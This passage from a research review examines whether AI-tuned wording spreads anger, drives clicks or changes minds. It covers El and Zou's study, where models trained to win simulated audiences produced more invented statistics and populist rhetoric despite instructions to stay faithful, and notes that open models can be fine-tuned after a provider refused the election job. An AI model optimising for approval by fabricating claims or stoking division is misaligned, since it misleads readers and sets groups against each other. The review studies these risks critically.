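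Some of the gain may come from having more ad variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform well, so having more options could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

The experiment is good evidence that click data can train a model to write text that real people click on more, but it provides little evidence about division. The largest groups of advertisers were in retail, professional services, entertainment and online shopping, and none of the listed categories was political. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure anger, deception or dislike of any group. A shoe shop has no obvious opponent to attack, so training on clicks on its ads may never show whether attacking an opponent gets more clicks.

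Training on news or politics could turn out differently. Robertson and colleagues found that negative words slightly raised the click-through rate of Upworthy headlines. A reward model trained on those headlines would probably learn to score negative wording higher, and the writing model would then produce more of it. The Meta team suggests using its method for marketing emails and for public campaigns on subjects such as vaccination. The same formula could be applied to a party's fundraising emails by changing only the source of the clicks.

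### Competing for simulated voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked directly for harmful side effects, including in politics. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which describes races to the bottom in which competition leads people to sacrifice things they value (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*). El and Zou wanted to know whether competing for an audience has that effect on language models.

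The study used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose the one they would buy from, vote for or like.

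The first of two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the message that most of the audience chose and throws the other away. The model then learns to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning it wrote down before composing it:

Loss = −log π(winner | source)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the winning text when given that source. It doesn't use the losing text, unlike DPO, which also teaches the model what to avoid.

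The second method, which El and Zou call text feedback, uses the audience's comments as well:

Loss = −log π(winner | source) − λ × Σ log π(comment i | source, both messages)

The sum runs over the 20 simulated people, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much the comments count. Learning to predict the comments too may teach the model why a message won, since the choices show only which one did.

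To measure success, El and Zou had the trained and untrained versions of a model write about the same source and let the audience choose. They report the excess win rate, which is the percentage of choices the trained version won, minus 50. A score of +7.5 means that it won 57.5% of the time. They also had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harm. These are the results for the two tasks closest to tuning a public message:

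| Model and method | Excess win rate, social media | Posts flagged as disinformation | Excess win rate, elections | Speeches flagged as populist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% | +2.4 | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% | +4.2 | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |

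The paper's most striking claim is that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation (both figures are in the second row). The share of posts flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from roughly 17 to 49 posts across 1,024 test articles. This is a real change, but over 95% of the posts still passed the check.

By contrast, Llama's share of flagged posts fell by 28.9% with text feedback, from about 80 posts to 57, while the model won more readers. A model can evidently become more appealing to this audience without making more things up. Even after training, Llama's share was higher than Qwen's.

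"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o checked only for numbers or statistics that weren't in the source. In one example, a post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. That error matters in a news post, but it isn't the sort of falsehood that sets groups against each other. The check would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss an invented accusation with no number in it.

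The populism results are more relevant to division and more consistent. GPT-4o checked speeches for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", and the share containing such language rose for both models with both methods. The increases were modest, between 1.4 and 3.3 percentage points, and roughly a quarter of the speeches contained such language before training. One untrained model called its candidate a "defender of our Constitution". After training, the speech was about fighting "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which gave the candidate an enemy, as the newcomers did in the library notice. The check only detects such language, so it doesn't show whether the model invented an attack or emphasised one from the candidate's biography.

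The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from two different models. The vote gain is from Llama trained with text feedback. The other two figures are from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. The Llama version that gained 4.9 produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has the same mismatch. The sales figures also mix the two training methods, though for a single model. None of this changes the overall pattern.

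The researchers also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the ones for sales and social media. But anyone can download Qwen or Llama and train it instead, and each training run in the study took only an hour or two on a single high-end graphics processor.

### How far simulated readers can stand in for real ones

El and Zou tested one of their results on people in an online survey. The 38 participants compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time.

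That is a very close match, but the statistical test behind it treats the 925 choices as independent. They came from 38 people looking at 49 products, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. More importantly, the survey covered only sales, and it tested whether the training worked on people, not whether people rewarded the harmful parts. It can't show whether real voters prefer the more populist speeches or whether real readers like a post more when it contains an invented number.

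El and Zou also cite research in which GPT-4 forecast the results of 70 survey experiments, and its forecasts had a 0.85 correlation with the actual effects. This suggests that a language model can predict fairly well how people respond on average. Training against a simulated audience requires more accuracy, because training searches for the texts that the simulation rates highest, including those it overrates. Meta had this problem with a reward model fitted to millions of real comparisons. The scores rose, but the ads got worse. A simulated reader could likewise be accurate for ordinary messages and wrong about the unusual ones that training finds.

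One possible mistake is that GPT-4o-mini favours text that resembles its own writing, as El and Zou acknowledge. Another is that the simulated readers were too credulous, since they saw only the two messages and couldn't tell when a figure wasn't in the source. Real people sometimes know when a claim is false and may punish a writer they catch inventing things, which El and Zou suggest could reduce the harm. But people scrolling through a feed rarely check sources, so it is hard to say how much difference this would make.

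The choice of simulated people also matters. The main experiments used short character biographies, and the two printed samples describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a town. The trained models won over this audience as well, but harms rose less consistently. Across the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm, harm rose in 18 with the first audience and 13 with the second. Qwen's 188.6% increase in disinformation shrank to 77.4% with text feedback and became an 11.9% decrease with rejection fine-tuning.

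Some of that variation is probably noise. The untrained Qwen model's share of flagged posts was 1.66% in one set of experiments and 2.70% in the other, even though neither audience had influenced it. The result for populism was more consistent. It rose in all four combinations with each audience, and by more with the second. Of the harms measured, populism seems the most likely to carry over to real readers, if any of them does.

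*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2025) used a different substitute for readers. The researchers collected 2.7 million comments on climate videos. They fine-tuned one Llama model on emotional comments from the most-liked tenth and another on randomly chosen emotional comments. They estimated how many likes each generated comment would get by looking up the likes on the most similar existing comment. The estimates were 7.25 likes for the first model and 2.20 for the second.

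The researchers never posted the comments, so the likes are only predicted, and the method is nearly circular. A model that has learned to sound like popular comments will produce text that resembles them, and the method then assigns that text their likes. But two similar comments can get very different numbers of likes depending on who posted them and when. The comments from the more "likable" model also resembled their nearest matches less closely, so the estimate for that model is the less reliable of the two.

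The best of several models tested by Dong and colleagues apparently relied heavily on length to predict which comments were popular. Given two real comments, it picked the one with more likes 88% of the time when the pairs were random, compared with 57% for Meta's model. When the two comments were of similar length, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than chance, though it recovered to 76% when the model also received information about the video. Using this model's predictions to train another model to write comments might therefore produce longer comments rather than angrier ones.

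The same study offers a little evidence for the worry that stronger claims attract more approval. A model trained on comments denying climate change had an estimate of 1.91 likes, compared with 2.37 for one trained on extreme denial. But the model trained on comments accepting climate change had an estimate of 3.23, so the audience's existing beliefs may matter more than how extreme a comment is.

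Experiments with simulated readers can show that a training method can produce populist or inaccurate text when nobody asked for it, even when the instructions forbid inaccuracy, but not how often this would happen with real readers or whether those readers would end up disliking anyone. To find out, researchers could extend El and Zou's survey by showing people the campaign speeches from before and after training, asking which candidate they prefer, and then asking how warmly they feel towards the other party.

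## Whether charged wording makes posts spread further

How far a message spreads is the easiest of its effects to study in real people, because platforms count shares, likes and comments automatically. Psychologists were using those counts to test the effect of charged words years before people could use ChatGPT to add them. Their best-known claim is moral contagion, the idea that a political post spreads further when it contains more moral-emotional words.

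### The moral contagion claim

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words, to count three kinds of words. Purely moral words, such as "duty", appeared only in the moral dictionary, and purely emotional words, such as "fear", appeared only in the emotional one. The 159 moral-emotional words, such as "hate", appeared in both.

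They then fitted a model that predicts how many retweets a tweet will get:

log(expected retweets) = a + b × (number of moral-emotional words) + other terms

The other terms control for purely moral and purely emotional words, the author's follower count, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet had a link, picture or video. The left side is a logarithm, so each extra moral-emotional word multiplies the expected number of retweets by e^b. The average factor across the three topics was 1.20 (b = 0.18), or 20% more retweets per word. Purely moral words made almost no difference, and purely emotional words were associated with more retweets on two of the topics.

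The average hides a lot of variation between positive and negative words:

| Topic | Tweets | Each moral-emotional word | Negative ones | Positive ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | +19% | +19% | +9% (borderline) |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | +17% | −13% | +92% |
| Climate change | 413,611 | +24% | +31% | +3% (could be chance) |

Most tweets about same-sex marriage at the time were celebrating it, and those with words like "hate" tended to get fewer retweets. Moral-emotional language is therefore not the same as angry language, and which kind spreads seems to depend on the mood of the conversation. Sadness was the only emotion with a consistent pattern, and was associated with about 27% fewer retweets on average. Models asked for emotional arguments tend to add words of sadness, so simply asking for more emotion could make a message spread less.

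Brady and colleagues also estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased retweets more among users on the poster's side than among those on the other side. If the same held for the divisive library notice, its wording would increase sharing mainly among long-standing residents rather than newcomers.

### The letters X, Y and Z

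Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data. They then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects including COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in two collections and fewer in one, and had no clear association in the other three. Adding controls such as follower counts reduced the COVID-19 effect from 15% to 1%, but the Mueller investigation effect only from 28% to 27%.

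Some of these failures are weak evidence against the claim. The collection about the 2017 Women's March had only 3,778 tweets, and its result is compatible with anything from 23% fewer retweets per charged word to 38% more, a range that includes the original 20% increase. The collection about the 2016 election contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it had no ordinary tweets for comparison.

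Burton and colleagues' other test is harder to dismiss. They counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet and ran the same analysis. Tweets with more of these letters tended to get more retweets in four of the six collections. In five, the letter count predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words did on its own.

Nobody thinks the letters cause retweets. Longer tweets tend to contain more of every letter and every kind of word, so length may partly explain the result. Whatever the reason, a meaningless count of letters passed much the same test that had seemed to confirm the effect of charged wording. Burton and colleagues cite a precedent in public health, where standard models have produced statistics suggesting that acne and height are contagious.

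They also showed how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. Most tweets get no retweets and a few get 100,000, so keeping or dropping the ten most popular tweets can change the result, and there is no agreed rule for which to do. They ran up to 40 defensible versions of the analysis on each of their three largest collections. The median effect of moral-emotional words was positive for COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation but negative for #MeToo, while the median effect of the letters X, Y and Z was positive for all three.

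This is a strong argument against inferring causation from word counts. It doesn't rule out an effect of moral-emotional words, and Burton and colleagues say moral contagion may well exist, since laboratory work seems to support it.

### The replication

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the original study on 849,266 new messages and pre-registered it, committing to a method before seeing the results. The topics included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the death of George Floyd and face masks, according to Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing.

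Brady and colleagues then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. In the published paper, the pooled estimate is 13% per word, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 20%. The often-cited figure of 12% comes from a 2021 draft, which Hendrix reported at the time. Both figures are well below the original 20%.

On Twitter and Facebook, political posts with more moral-emotional words do get shared more on average, and the pattern isn't a chance result from three topics. The dispute has narrowed to whether the wording causes the extra sharing. If something else drives both, a pre-registered study will find the same correlation in new data. Burton and colleagues had already warned that pre-registration wouldn't solve this problem.

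The size of the effect is also less settled than a narrow interval suggests, because it depends on how researchers measure moral content. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a short research note on unfinished work, used a small OpenAI model to judge the moral content of tweets in all nine earlier collections. Moral content was associated with significantly more retweets in seven of them. For gun control, it was associated with 3.73 times as many retweets when measured by the model, but 0.98 times as many, or practically no effect, when measured by a dictionary count.

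The model classified whole tweets for moral content of any kind, which is broader than moral-emotional words, and its results aren't on the same scale as a count of words. The comparison also looks uneven. For the three original topics, the note's dictionary figures match the published figures for purely moral words, but for most of the other topics they match those for moral-emotional words. The note supports the view that moralised tweets spread more, but it provides little evidence of how much one extra word adds.

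### What three extra words would do

Suppose the library group's posts get ten shares on average, and a model adds three moral-emotional words to the next one. At 13% per word, the expected number of shares is:

10 × 1.13³ ≈ 14.4

A 12% increase compounded three times multiplies shares by 1.12³, or about 1.40, so 10 shares become 14. The ends of the confidence interval give 12 and 17 shares. Because the percentages multiply a baseline, charged wording does little for a writer with no audience. About 70% of the tweets in the original study got no retweets, and a 44% increase adds almost nothing to a baseline near zero.

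The library group can't count on even those four extra shares, because the original study found only a correlation. About 70% of its users contributed only one tweet, so the analysis mostly compares tweets by different people. Someone who writes "shame" and "evil" may also post at the height of a scandal, or have followers who enjoy a fight. The study controlled for the number of followers, but not for how keen they are. If the library group uses the same words without a similar occasion or similar followers, it may get no extra shares.

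The formula also assumes that the third charged word helps a post spread as much as the first. That may be true of posts by people who chose their words because they were angry. It's less likely when a model has added "shameful", "evil" and "betrayal" to a mild notice about opening hours, since readers may notice that the language doesn't fit the subject.

People can only share posts they see. If a platform's software shows charged posts to more people, those posts will collect more shares even if each reader is no more likely to pass them on. A retweet count therefore reflects both how widely the platform showed a post and how many of its readers chose to share it.

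### Words about the other side

Naming political opponents is associated with a much larger increase in sharing than using moral-emotional words. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by US news organisations and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. For Democrats and liberal outlets, out-group terms were the names of Republican politicians and words such as "conservative" and "far-right". For Republicans and conservative outlets, they were the equivalent terms for Democrats and liberals.

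These are the average changes in sharing for each additional word:

| Type of word | Change in sharing |
|---|---|
| Out-group term | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| In-group term | +5% (could be chance) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Rathje and colleagues describe the top figure as 67% higher odds of sharing, but their model predicts the logarithm of the number of shares, so the figure is more naturally read as roughly 67% more shares. The increase was 41% for news organisations and 99% for members of Congress, whose followers are presumably more partisan. It didn't differ reliably between left and right or between the two platforms.

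The researchers tested each kind of out-group term separately, because the study's results might only have reflected interest in Donald Trump, who was president for most of the period. General labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing" were associated with 91% more sharing, so famous names can't account for the whole effect.

A more serious limitation is that counting out-group terms can't distinguish attacks on opponents from neutral mentions of them. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet, with nearly 83,000 shares, was "BREAKING: PRESIDENT TRUMP HAS BEEN IMPEACHED". It contains an out-group term but is a plain report of major news.

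Readers' reactions suggest that much of this material was hostile, or at least that readers took it that way. On Facebook, each out-group term was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions, and each in-group term with 57% more "love" reactions. Out-group terms were also associated with many more "haha" reactions, so some of the sharing was probably mockery.

These are correlations, and politicians may name their opponents mainly when they have major news to share. The finding also comes from two national parties at a time of unusually high polarisation. Naming a less familiar group, such as "the newcomers on the hill", may not spread a post as much as naming "Republicans", because fewer readers will have a settled opinion of the group.

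### Experiments on sharing and clicking

To find out whether the words themselves cause sharing, researchers have to vary the wording and assign readers to versions at random. In five pre-registered experiments with 2,498 people, Brady and Van Bavel (2025, *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*) found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them. People who identified strongly with their party or held more extreme views were especially willing to share these messages.

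These experiments provide the causal evidence that the tweet counts lacked, but they measured whether people said they would share a message, which is weaker evidence than actual sharing. People can say this without consequences and without friends or colleagues watching. The experiments therefore make it likely that moral contagion is partly causal, but they don't show that the causal effect is 13% per word.

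They do suggest that partisans may share morally charged messages to show loyalty. When partisans chose to share such messages, other people saw them as more loyal to their own side, but also as less open-minded and less worthwhile for the other side to talk to. This has both a benefit and a risk for the library group, which needs the newcomers' friends on the council to keep talking to it.

The best evidence on real behaviour comes from headlines. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) analysed 43,932 headlines, with 164 million views, from Upworthy's archive of randomised headline tests. Negative language raised the click-through rate by 4.3%, language about group identity by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. The combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, so using both kinds of language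 together gave no extra boost.

The target of the negativity made a much bigger difference. Negative language about an out-group raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negative language about the reader's own group. This fits what Rathje and colleagues found on social media. The figures come from randomised tests in which the site, not the readers or an algorithm, decided how many people saw each headline.

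The gain is small in absolute terms. A 14.1% increase would raise Upworthy's average click-through rate from 1.39% to about 1.59%, which is about two extra clicks per thousand views. The library group would not notice the difference, but the extra clicks add up across millions of readers.

Upworthy assigned visitors to headlines at random, but its writers chose the words, so a headline that attacks an out-group may differ in other ways from the headlines it was tested against, such as being more specific. The estimates therefore don't quite isolate the effect of adding such language to a finished headline.

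A headline can attract clicks without being shared, because sharing is public and some readers would be embarrassed to pass the article on. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) covered 95,282 articles from four US and UK news sites. Users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to the negative ones, though this is a correlation and its size varied by site and platform.

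*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* casts doubt on any general rule about negativity, using a much broader set of more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms. On average, negative language had no effect on engagement, but it increased engagement on some platforms and reduced it on others. Neither the content nor the structure of the platforms explained the difference.

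Five accompanying experiments with 8,369 people suggest that the effect of negative language depends on readers' goals. Readers who wanted credible information tended to see it as an attempt to manipulate them and engaged less, while those who wanted to enjoy themselves could find it more appealing. This may explain why the results from Upworthy, a single site that specialised in headlines people found hard to resist, don't generalise. A resident checking a notice for the library's closing time is more like the readers who wanted credible information.

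The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Negativity alone had only a modest effect even at Upworthy, and the large effect came from negativity about an out-group. The tests on 398 platforms looked at negative language in general, so they don't show whether attacks on an out-group would attract clicks elsewhere.

### Where positive posts do better

Nearly all the social media evidence so far comes from political posts on Twitter and Facebook. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied LinkedIn, a professional networking site. They took 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026 and used detection software to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how heavily AI had written or edited each one.

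Comparing posts by the same author controls for some people being more popular than others. Each 0.1 rise in a post's AI score went with 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments). Posts by authors who began to use more AI received 5.6% more engagement in the second half of the period than in the first, while posts by authors who cut back received 6.4% less.

The researchers then estimated how much of the association between AI use and engagement was explained by particular features of the posts. Length accounted for 59.9% of it. AI-assisted posts were longer, and a post twice as long as its author's other posts got 24% more engagement. Links accounted for another 34%, because AI-assisted posts contained fewer of them and posts with links got less engagement. Explicit requests for a response and questions at the end together accounted for 4.8%.

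More positive posts got more engagement. On a scale from entirely negative to entirely positive, moving from the midpoint to the positive end was associated with about 35% more engagement. AI-assisted posts were very slightly less positive than the same people's other posts, so their tone slightly reduced their engagement. These results don't suggest that AI-assisted posts get attention on LinkedIn by making people angry.

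The data include one tactic from the urgent library notice, a direct request to readers. Posts that asked readers to comment got about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, after accounting for length and other features. AI-assisted posts contained more of these requests. What the author offers in return probably also affects the number of comments. In one example, the author promised to send something to everyone who commented "TRUST". The data had no share counts, so it is unknown whether asking readers to share a post increases sharing.

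The study is observational, and, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, people may use AI for the posts they care about most. The detection software also makes mistakes, classifying 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT's release as "AI-generated". Few of the posts were about politics, only 1.6% among the heaviest AI users and 5.9% among the lightest.

So the contrast with Twitter may come from the subject as much as from the website. People on LinkedIn are also writing in front of colleagues and possible employers, which gives them a reason to be pleasant. Either way, a rule learned from politicians' tweets would be poor advice on LinkedIn. Similarly, a model trained on engagement would learn to write combative posts from Twitter data and cheerful ones from LinkedIn data.

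Audiences on a single platform can also differ in which moral wording they are willing to share. Dolan (2026), in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, reports research in which liberals were less willing to share a cause they supported when the message appealed to values associated with conservatives.

Who or what a message blames may also affect how far it spreads. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue as the fault of individuals. On questions about how institutions govern, the effect weakened or even reversed. By that logic, the library notice would spread further if it blamed a named councillor than if it blamed the budget process. Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than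 verified and institutional accounts did, so it might help the residents' posts more than the council's.

### How ranking by replies can reward anger

Most large platforms don't show posts in the order people wrote them. Software predicts how each user will respond to each post, then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. In simplified form:

Score = w_like × P(like) + w_share × P(share) + w_reply × P(reply)

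Each P is the predicted probability of a response, and each weight w sets how much that response counts. The formula has no term for what the user feels while replying, so an insult counts as much as a thank-you.

Take the plain and divisive library notices, with invented numbers, and ignore shares. Suppose 5% of readers would like the plain notice and 0.2% would reply to it. The divisive one gets fewer likes, 3%, but 1% of readers reply, many of them offended newcomers. If a like and a reply both have a weight of 1, the plain notice wins by 0.052 to 0.040. If a reply has a weight of 20, the scores are:

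Plain: 1 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.002 = 0.09

Divisive: 1 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.23

The divisive notice now ranks far higher, although fewer people like it. The people who object to it have helped it spread by replying, and each further reply gives the software more data showing that they respond to such posts.

Something like this seems to have happened on X, formerly Twitter. In September and October 2024, Ziv Epstein of Stanford University and his co-authors recruited 715 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their values, such as tolerance and dominance. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes the results.

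Posts from accounts people chose to follow reflected their stated values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that people agreed with, but replies often went to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more common responses. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein doesn't know why. X may have had more right-wing posts for them to argue with, or they may have been more inclined to argue.

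The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has confirmed the main point. He wrote in response to the article in August 2026 that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make them angry. By his own account, the company had since made predicted replies count 15 times as much when the post came from a friend, and this had cut ragebait to roughly a tenth of its previous level. A field experiment that re-ranked X feeds has directly tested the separate question of whether seeing such posts makes people more hostile.

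If Bier is right, a post worded to provoke strangers could have reached many people on X early in the summer of 2026 and far fewer by August, even though neither the wording nor the readers had changed. A model fine-tuned on engagement data from before the change would keep producing posts suited to the old ranking system.

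## Whether charged wording changes minds

A post that spreads widely has more chances to change minds, but its readers may not find it convincing. A direct test would give people the same argument in either plain or charged wording and compare how far their opinions move. Researchers don't seem to have run quite that experiment with AI rewrites. The closest is the fallacy study by Chen, Greschner and colleagues, in which readers rated emotional rewrites as hardly more convincing than the originals, though these ratings don't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

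Other experiments vary the writer's voice, the kind of argument or the reader's mood. Together, they suggest that facts persuade more reliably than charged language, though anger may sometimes help.

### Messages and conversations

Tuning produces a single piece of text, such as the library notice. Most recent studies of AI persuasion test conversations instead, where a chatbot can answer objections and keep adding arguments for several minutes.

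In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some British participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a model, while others discussed the issue with the same model. Conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average. On a 100-point scale of agreement, a conversation moved opinions further than a message did, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. Those differences are 41% and 52% of the messages' own effects, so the messages alone must have moved opinions by about 7 points.

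Results from conversations therefore probably overstate what a notice can do. Even 7 points is high for a written message. Other experiments have found smaller effects, and the team chose some of its issues because people held moderate views on them, which left room for opinions to move.

### What one written message can do

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message, and rated it again. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages, with no instruction about tone. Members of the public wrote others, competing for a $100 prize. In a further condition, people read five AI messages and picked the one they thought most persuasive. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of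 skiing.

These are the gains in support compared with the control group:

| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | +3.62 | +3.36 | +5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | +1.81 | +2.35 | +2.35 |
| Carbon tax and three others | +3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The differences in effect between AI and human messages could easily be due to chance. Across the first two experiments, picking from five drafts added about 0.9 points to the effect of an AI message, though this gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). If the gain is real, it is large relative to the total effect of 2 to 4 points, and a group using a model could produce more persuasive messages by choosing carefully among calm drafts than by accepting the first one.

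Readers rated the AI authors as better informed, more logical and about 7 points less angry than the human authors. Software that counts emotional words found no significant difference in overall tone, so readers may have inferred the anger from something else. For example, the human authors used "they" almost twice as often and used more than twice as many negations.

Bai and colleagues estimate that the calmer voice added about 0.3 points of persuasion. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case how angry the writer seemed. The estimate is only suggestive, because the researchers did not vary anger itself and a writer who sounds calm may also argue better. It does count against the idea that a message has to sound angry to persuade.

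Writing in a partisan voice is closer to tuning a message for division. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested messages that GPT-4 wrote in the language of Democrats or Republicans, without naming either party. GPT-4 also wrote plain versions, and professional political consultants wrote their own. The 4,955 American participants read arguments for or against vaccine mandates, deporting illegal immigrants, and the claim that US elections are rigged.

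Overall, messages in the voice of the reader's own party had no significant advantage over plain ones. They did 1.2 points better when arguing for a position and 1.3 points worse when arguing against one. The p-value for the 1.2-point gain (0.258) implies a plausible range from about 0.9 points worse to 3.4 points better. That range includes an advantage as large as the whole effect of one of Bai and colleagues' messages, but the two results together give little reason to expect one that large.

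The party voice made more difference on some claims. Messages saying that elections are rigged moved readers 4.3 points further in their own party's voice than in the other party's, and messages against vaccine mandates moved them 3.7 points further. But readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may have imitated the parties poorly. The experiment also didn't test attacks on another group, which are different from sounding like a member of the reader's own group.

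GPT-4's plain messages beat the consultants' messages by roughly 3 to 6 points on right-leaning positions and about matched them on left-leaning ones. The difference between right and left may reflect these particular consultants, but the results suggest that a campaign can get professional-quality persuasion from a model without charged wording.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, kept the arguments similar and changed how GPT-4 delivered them. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, the model argued against each person's existing view, either on immigration or on the role of teachers' political views in the classroom. It used one of four approaches:

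- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation that argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions and encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds

The researchers had a model summarise each text in one sentence to check that the arguments were similar, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the four approaches. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so any advantage from a more elaborate approach is probably smaller than that.

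The four approaches differed in tailoring and interaction, not in emotional tone, so the study doesn't directly test charged wording. It does suggest that an argument's content matters more than how it is presented. The study found no advantage for conversation, which conflicts with the *Levers* result, perhaps because Argyle and colleagues' conversations lasted a few minutes at most.

In the same experiments, people who moved closer to their opponents' position mostly didn't come to see those opponents as more reasonable or more worthy of respect. The exception was the conversations about education, where the model often generated arguments for tolerance.

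### Facts against other strategies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* compares different kinds of persuasive content in three experiments, which covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, show that other people agree, or appeal to the user's moral values, which researchers call moral reframing.

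The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing (drawing out people's own views before arguing) both did significantly worse than the basic instruction. None of the eight instructions asked for anger, fear or hostility, so the results don't show whether facts would persuade people more than outrage would.

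Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but there were only eight instructions to compare, so its plausible range is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

Messages with more claims also contained more false ones. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. In one test, when the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it became no more persuasive.

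The team also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. El and Zou's models, which learned from the choices of simulated voters, had come to use more populist language instead. The two set-ups differ too much to compare cleanly, but they suggest that training for persuasion needn't produce the same kind of text as training for approval.

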